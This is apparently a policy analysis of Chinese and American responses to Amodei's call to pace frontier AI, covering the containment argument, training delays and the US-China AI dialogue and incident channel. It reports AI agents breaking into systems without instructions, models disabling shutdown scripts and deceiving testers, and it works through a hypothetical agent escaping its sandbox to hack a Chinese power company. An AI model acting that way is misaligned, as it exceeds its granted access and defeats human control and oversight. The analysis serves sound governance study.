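- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, lasting access like that of employees. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
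- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training". He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

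Amodei would limit any slowdown because of China. He wrote that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and OhmyNews summarises his position as allowing the United States to slow down only by as much as it is ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible".

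To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also called for AI companies to guard their model weights better and for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. He predicted that these measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

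Other industry leaders backed him, though mostly in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and OhmyNews adds that neither publicly backed the measures against China.

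### What the ministries said

At the foreign ministry's press conference on 14 September, a reporter asked about American calls for a slowdown and the claim that China's AI threatened the United States. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should work to make it open, inclusive and beneficial. According to the Chinese text in Legal Daily, he said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster KPBS, translates the phrase more freely as "fearmongering".

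Guo did not say whether companies should slow down. Xinhua headlined its report with his point that threat narratives serve nobody's interests. The next day, Guo called for true multilateralism and said that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. OhmyNews concludes that China objected less to limits on the pace of AI development than to an American company writing them.

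The commerce ministry was harsher, but it was already in a separate dispute with Washington. On 8 September, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry replied that the accusation had no basis, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It also said it was willing to hold constructive talks on AI.

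*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan took the remark from the Global Times, so it is weaker evidence than Guo's published answer. If the report is accurate, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as American government policy.

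### What the Global Times said

The "Cold War" charge comes from *Targeting China's AI*, a Global Times commentary of 13 September. It describes the essay as "packed with containment provisions" and accuses Amodei of wanting to choke off China's AI before negotiating a slowdown. It also calls "technological runaway" a danger for all humanity and argues that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

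A state newspaper's opinions are not government policy, though they can show which criticisms the authorities are happy to see in print. Foreign commentators sometimes confuse the two, as when Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping himself. The comparison did not begin in Beijing, because The Decoder, a Western technology site, had already applied the same phrase to an earlier Amodei essay.

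The newspaper followed up with interviews in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to ask China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which compete on price and performance.

OhmyNews cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models processed about half of all tokens on the service in the first week of September and had been ahead of American ones for 19 weeks. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but a company in Anthropic's position would have commercial reasons to worry about Chinese competition.

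### The containment argument

The claim that American safety appeals serve to hold China back does not have to depend on guesses about Amodei's sincerity. It can be built from what he wrote:

1. American companies lead in frontier AI, and Amodei would have them slow down only as far as that lead allows.
2. In the same essay, he asks for controls that he expects to slow China and widen the lead.
3. American companies and other democracies could settle the safety standards before China had any say in them.
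4. China would therefore risk falling further behind under rules that its rival had written.
5. No government should accept such terms if it can negotiate better ones.

The conclusion is that China should reject the plan as it stands, however dangerous AI may be.

There is good textual support for this. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic had set out the same goal in a policy paper on the AI competition in 2028. In the paper's favourable scenario, democracies hold a "commanding lead" after tightening controls on computing power.

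The fourth premise is the weakest, because a slowdown narrows the American lead while export controls widen it. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow down by three. Their lead shrinks to four months if tighter controls delay Chinese companies by one month, but grows to eight if the delay is five months. Amodei expected the lead to grow, but the United States already had export controls, and nobody can say with much confidence how much difference stricter ones would make.

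Some Western critics fear that Anthropic's plan would instead help China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump that the country that wins in AI wins overall. Leavy mainly criticizes the slowdown, while the Global Times mainly criticizes the controls, which helps explain why one sees the plan as a gift to China and the other sees it as a blockade.

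Even if all five premises are true, they don't justify refusing to talk. China's agreement matters only for global coordination, whose terms Amodei left open. Beijing could reject the export controls and still negotiate about shared dangers, which is close to what both ministries said they wanted.

### Which measures are about safety?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, made a more careful version of the Chinese objection in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. Sun accepted that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But Sun said that if the final test becomes whether a measure delays China's progress, such measures can easily turn into competition policy, with security used as a tool to restrict a rival.

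The measures can therefore be sorted by whether each would still make sense if the United States and China were not rivals. The middle column below is a judgement on this. The last column draws on NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, except for the entry on model weights.

| Measure | Safety case without the rivalry | American practice in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
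| No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment for China | Weak, since it makes no particular model safer | Controls on the most advanced chips, but openness to selling Nvidia's H200 |
| Action on smuggling and remote computing | Weak, since it mainly enforces the chip ban | No harsher measures against smuggling in South-East Asia |
| Action on distillation | Moderate, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards | Public accusations, but no sanctions on the companies |
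| Better protection of model weights | Strong, since criminals could steal them too | A request to AI companies as well as a matter for government |

Amodei would probably answer that the rivalry can't be set aside. In his view, democracies can slow down only if they have a secure lead, so chip controls make that slowdown possible. This argument is coherent for Washington, but it gives Beijing no reason to welcome the controls. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to demand a Chinese lead before China slows down.

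### Motives and evidence

Even if Anthropic profits from reports that agents broke into systems they had no instructions to attack, the reports could still be true and the danger real. METR, which is independent of Anthropic, has published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company. China's Framework 3.0 also includes such cases. They come from industry reports, so they are not separate evidence, but TC260 evidently found the reports credible.

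Nobody can yet verify that a swarm could seize the internet within a year, so readers partly have to trust Amodei's judgement, and his motives matter more than they would if outsiders could check the claim. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations, Liu said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

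Chinese academics had made similar points before September. In July, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's earlier policy proposals, including the gap between technology companies' safety claims and their interests.

The claim about China has less support than the claim about misbehaving agents. In *The Race to What?*, the American critic Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. If the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, which country develops it matters less than Amodei's argument requires.

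Zhang (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026) thinks many Chinese observers misjudge Amodei's motives. Analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot, so they underestimate how sincerely some Americans believe both that AI is dangerous and that democracies must lead in it. When Zhang explained this worldview to a Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the attendee asked whether that was really all there was to it. If Amodei is sincere, he isn't using safety as a pretext, but the export controls would affect Chinese companies in the same way.

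### What Anthropic's training delay shows

Anthropic has since accepted delays to its own work. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. Outside evaluators had already started work at the company.

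This is evidence against the view that the September essay was only marketing. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November, so a delay announced eleven days later could not raise the offer price. Any lost time also helps OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for caution. Amodei writes that job candidates choose the company for its responsible practices, and that it can set an example for the industry more effectively if it is ahead.

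The delay is a much weaker answer to the containment argument, whose proponents already assume that the leader will slow down within its lead. Webster estimated in July that Chinese models were roughly six months behind American ones, and a six-week delay is well within that lead. Amodei also repeated in November that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

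The benefit to safety may be small too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A Chinese official could reasonably ask for a larger sacrifice before accepting American restraint as a reason to slow down. A delay that made Anthropic lose its lead, or an offer to relax some export controls in exchange for verified Chinese restraint, would be much harder to explain as containment.

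### What Washington's refusal shows

Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. KPBS reports that he also described efforts to make his administration intervene as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

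His reaction makes it hard to believe that the essay was part of a coordinated American plan. Washington was also doing less than Amodei wanted on chips, smuggling and distillation, partly because it feared Beijing would restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones. In its reported remark, the commerce ministry was blaming Washington for a proposal that the American president had just attacked.

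But Trump's refusal also supports a different Chinese worry, because he and Amodei both wanted to keep China behind even though they disagreed about how fast to develop AI. Beijing could therefore expect American pressure whichever of them prevailed. The refusal also meant that if Chinese companies had slowed down in September, they would have done so alone while their strongest competitors went on.

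The White House did not reject the whole plan. By November it had issued an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Both governments may find outside evaluation easier to accept than a limit on the speed of AI development, because neither country would have to give up its position. The two presidents were due to meet on 24 September, which gave Beijing a reason to criticise the essay without ruling out talks.

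### Chinese experts who accept the danger

Several of Amodei's Chinese critics partly agree with him. Liu Shaoshan told the Global Times that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian, who criticised Amodei's commercial motives, had proposed technical exchanges with the United States on safety testing months earlier. Chen also expressed alarm about AI in an article that same weekend. Rao (2026) reported both the warnings about AI and the rejection of a slowdown in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

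Sun said the two countries disagree less about whether safety matters than about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. Sun suggested starting with a few risks that neither side wants and both can verify, then building from there. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, agreed that a minimum of cooperation was necessary despite the lack of trust. Zhu said China cares about model safety but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat.

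Public Chinese support for a joint slowdown is harder to find. The clearest example is still from 2023, when Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi signed the open letter for a pause. They signed it three years before Amodei's essay, and their signatures don't show what they think of his plan, which comes with export controls that were not among the letter's requests.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer than other Chinese leaders to endorsing a slowdown when he warned against "reckless competition among countries" at Davos in January 2025, but he did not propose a slower pace. MIRI counts the remark as a sign of willingness to coordinate. In private conversations, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism about a slowdown than outright rejection, so some experts might support a fairer plan but see little to gain from saying so in public.

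In a blog post of 13 September that spread widely in China, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described the problem that a joint slowdown would solve. He wrote that within a year AI would probably match his skill at writing low-level code for AI chips. He argued that if he stopped working or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

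That is a good argument for an agreement that binds everyone, but Liu drew a different conclusion. He wants companies to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, because he fears that a few firms will control it. He compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that Zhang condemns. Liu mainly fears job losses and concentrated power rather than loss of control, and a slowdown led by the leading companies would concentrate power further.

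### Could the backlash reach Chinese safety researchers?

Chinese researchers who study the dangers Amodei describes could suffer from the anger at him, because many of their concepts and methods come from abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software for its frontier risk tests, and researchers anywhere who study misbehaving agents have to rely on incidents that American companies disclose.

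Suppose a doctoral student in Shanghai applies for a grant to test whether Chinese models resist shutdown, and cites studies by Anthropic and METR. A reviewer who accepts the containment argument might ask why Chinese money should support an American company's agenda. The student would have to defend the sources as well as the experiment. A project on when a developer should delay a model would be even harder to defend, because its conclusions could resemble Amodei's proposal.

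Zhang provides the best available evidence that such suspicion is spreading. Comments on Liu Shengyu's post were overwhelmingly supportive. Some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang says that the Chinese technologists who know the American AI community best are starting to think that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates it. State-owned media covered the post sympathetically, and it was still online on 18 September.

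This is evidence of hostility towards American companies, mostly from people who chose to comment online. It doesn't show that officials or universities treat Chinese safety researchers differently. No Chinese researcher is publicly known to have lost a grant, a job or a publication for using Amodei's arguments. The NeurIPS dispute in March is a partial parallel, because some Chinese scientists reportedly didn't submit papers out of fear for their careers. If safety researchers are quietly changing their topics for the same reason, outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

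Citing official Chinese texts gives researchers some protection. The student in Shanghai could cite Xi's July call for measures against loss of control, or Framework 3.0's cases of disabled shutdown scripts, and cite Anthropic only in the technical references. That would work well for shutdown tests but help much less with research on slowing development, because Framework 3.0 calls development the "first priority".

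## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

China's foreign ministry complained about American "threat narratives" and, twelve days later, announced that China and the United States would set up a government dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement is short, and neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident.

### From San Francisco to Washington

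In November 2023, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting was unproductive. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal AI dialogue for two years, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Foreign Policy*, although experts continued to meet unofficially.

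When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

After Reuters reported in July that talks were planned, some Chinese commentators suggested that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). When a reporter asked on 7 September whether talks would take place within weeks, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were keeping in touch on AI.

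Officials met later that month, during the eighth round of trade talks. The commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, *United Daily News* reported, so the officials who negotiate tariffs and export controls also handled AI.

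### The September texts compared

Xi and Trump met in Washington from 24 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own the next day. The table uses the wording quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

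| Point | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
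| Term for the technology | "AI" throughout | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |

The only real disagreement is over the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but the ministry kept writing "AI". The name could matter if officials ever draft detailed rules, because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to those would not cover today's misbehaving agents. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so it probably didn't intend that limit.

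Neither government promised to slow development, restrict any model or share test results. On 28 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China was willing to use it but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position lets Beijing talk to Washington without accepting that two countries should set the rules for everyone. Accepting that would undercut China's appeal to developing countries.

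### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

Most details of the plans come from Bessent. At a dinner in New York on 10 November, he said the two countries were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He had earlier suggested discussing agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

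China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but its summary includes no remarks from him about warnings or model tests. Two days later, a China Daily editorial supported AI talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports to China at the same time. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

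Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

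Bessent gave a fuller version the next day, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting lists no specific limits on military systems either.

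Such an understanding is plausible, since it would extend the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is one American official's television interview. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. *United Daily News* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but named no official. On 24 November, Caixin described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result.

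### What the channel still lacks

Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan to AFP, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The channel would need different people for each. Cyber defence staff could deal with an intrusion but would be little help in a market crash, and a stolen model would probably lead one government to accuse the other.

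Bessent said either side should be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings are easiest to give when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they work badly for the open-weight models that many Chinese companies publish. If criminals download one and use it to attack an American hospital from a rented server in a third country, the developer and the Chinese government may not learn of the attack before the hospital does.

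The public statements also leave out who will staff the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng set it up, but trade officials can't investigate a network intrusion at short notice. In China, the CAC, the MSS and the industry ministry could all claim the job. The MSS would probably know the most about an intrusion but be the least willing to discuss it with Americans.

Nor have the governments said what follows an alert. They would need to settle, at a minimum:

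- how quickly the other side must reply, and whether it may refuse;
- whether it may pass the warning to companies or to other countries;
- whether it may later use the warning as evidence for sanctions.

An official who expects that reporting an incident will bring penalties on one of their country's AI companies has a good reason not to report it, which could leave the channel unused.

Talks between the two militaries suggest how long such details can take to settle. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. The two sides still had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

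### An example: an American agent in a Chinese network

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

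Suppose an American company leaves an agent running overnight on a programming task. The agent escapes its test environment to get more computing power, finds a flaw in a Chinese power company's server, breaks in and copies some passwords. Engineers in China see a skilled intrusion from American IP addresses. The intrusion looks much like the automated attack that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described in September.

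The first useful message could be short. Washington could tell Beijing that an AI agent had escaped, that the company had stopped it, and which network addresses it had used. Chinese engineers could check part of this immediately by seeing whether traffic from those addresses had stopped.

Showing that nobody ordered the intrusion would take much more.

| What needs showing | What a government would have to reveal | Why its security services would hesitate |
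|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the target itself | United States: the agent's instructions and a record of every step | The record is a guide to the attack and shows what an unreleased model can do |
| American spies were not involved | United States: who could control the agent, and the company's government contracts | Some contracts may be secret, and a refusal to answer next time would look like guilt |
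| No hidden access remains | United States: the flaw, the copied passwords and any programs left behind | American intelligence may use the same flaw elsewhere |
| The American record is genuine | China: its own network records for the same hours | They show what Chinese defenders can detect and where they are weak |

If the Chinese records matched the American ones, Beijing would know that both described the same intrusion, but not whether it was an accident. An intelligence service could have given the agent innocent-looking instructions, or removed the incriminating ones before handing over the record.

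The timing of the warning might be better evidence than the logs. A spy agency has little reason to report its own operation before anyone notices it, so a call from Washington before the power company found the intruder would be fairly convincing. An explanation after Beijing complained would be much less convincing. But Washington can call early only if the American AI company notices the intrusion quickly and reports it.

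The MSS would also worry that once both governments accept that AI agents sometimes break into networks on their own, any spy agency caught hacking could blame an AI agent. American agencies would have the same worry if the roles were reversed. The channel could still limit the damage from a real accident by helping engineers fix the vulnerability and giving leaders a reason to wait before retaliating.

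### "AI safety in parallel"

Two months before the Washington agreement, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposed a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce AI risks at home because its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments would share some knowledge about emerging threats and how to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

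He expects that shared methods could make systems in both countries safer, which matters because an accident in one could spread to the other. He also expects regular contact to let each side see what precautions the other takes. Without that information, leaders tend to assume that their rival has given up on safety to go faster, and feel more pressure to do the same.

The approach doesn't require the Americans to rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously". Sheehan argues that a long technical discussion often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and worked on safeguards. For example, an official who can explain how a shutdown test failed and what the testers changed afterwards has probably seen such a test.

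This argument is reasonable, but it depends on who attends. A skilled delegation could give a misleading impression of how companies at home behave. An unskilled one could make serious work look like neglect, as the mostly diplomatic Chinese delegation in Geneva may have done.

### What rivals can share

Sheehan offers a rough test for what to share. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would want even its adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure either effect that precisely. The decision to share depends on the balance between the two effects because researchers can learn something about how models work from almost any useful safety method.

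The table applies this test to the kinds of knowledge the dialogue might cover. The sorting is a judgement.

| Kind of knowledge | Fairly safe to share | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to check whether a model disables its off switch, and how to score the result | Prompts or training that draw out weapons knowledge |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, how staff noticed and what stopped it | Working attack code, unrepaired flaws and complete logs |
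| Emergency procedures | Contact points, deadlines and who can order a shutdown | Which networks the state monitors, and how |
| Regulation | Duties before release, and standards for agents | Confidential results from reviews of unreleased models |

Some of this sharing already happens through publication, as with the British testing software that Shanghai AI Laboratory used. An official dialogue would help most when publication is too slow or too risky, for example when a company finds a new kind of failure and has no remedy yet.

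Tests of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons are among the hardest to share, because the questions and correct answers are partly a guide to making them. Sheehan suggests that officials discuss broader approaches to testing when the details are too dangerous to share. They could compare who reviews such tests and what result should delay a release, without exchanging the questions.

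Regulation is easier to discuss, and China has more to offer there. Sheehan points to its existing rules on testing, labelling and companion chatbots, though he doesn't want the United States to copy the political controls that come with them. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Many of these requirements are already public, so officials could compare them without handing over any technology.

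Some Chinese scholars earlier preferred subjects further from frontier models. CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* presents work by Tsinghua researchers, who thought the talks agreed in 2023 would be more fruitful on AI's effects on society and the use of AI against crime and terrorism than on defence. Talks on those subjects would expose few secrets, but they would do little about an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

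### Objections to a limited exchange

People who want binding limits think this is far too little. Jeffrey Prescott argued in Carnegie's *Emissary* blog that the September summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

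Their case has some merit, because information alone doesn't remove the pressure to race. Two companies might both know that their newest models deceive testers and still release them, because each expects the other to. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology develops in certain ways.

A treaty would raise the same problem as the power company example, but on a much larger scale. Governments that hesitate to hand over one agent's records would have to let inspectors see how their leading companies train models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Limited exchanges might make a treaty easier later by giving both sides shared definitions and tests, but there is no evidence yet that they will.

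Others want less contact. After the September summit, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" American AI work with China's, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He put the US lead at one to two years. In November, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by *United Daily News*.

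Trump's objection is stronger against exchanging testing practices than against sharing incident warnings. If American testers are ahead, they will teach more than they learn at first, and a good test can show a developer which abilities to improve. A warning about an escaped agent reveals much less. Trump approved the incident channel, so he evidently doesn't object to all contact, but the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects is closer to what Trump said he didn't want. Sheehan answers that the American lead in safety testing may not last and that the next advance could come from China.

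Sheehan thinks American officials should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession won't do it well. Safety and chip controls will be difficult to keep separate when both are part of the same trade talks. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its remote-access rules to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry also condemned sanctions that Bessent's Treasury Department had imposed on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

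Beijing has not publicly made the AI dialogue depend on those disputes. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety three days after the remote-access rules came out. He Lifeng may be taking a harder line in private. The two presidents were due to meet again in December.
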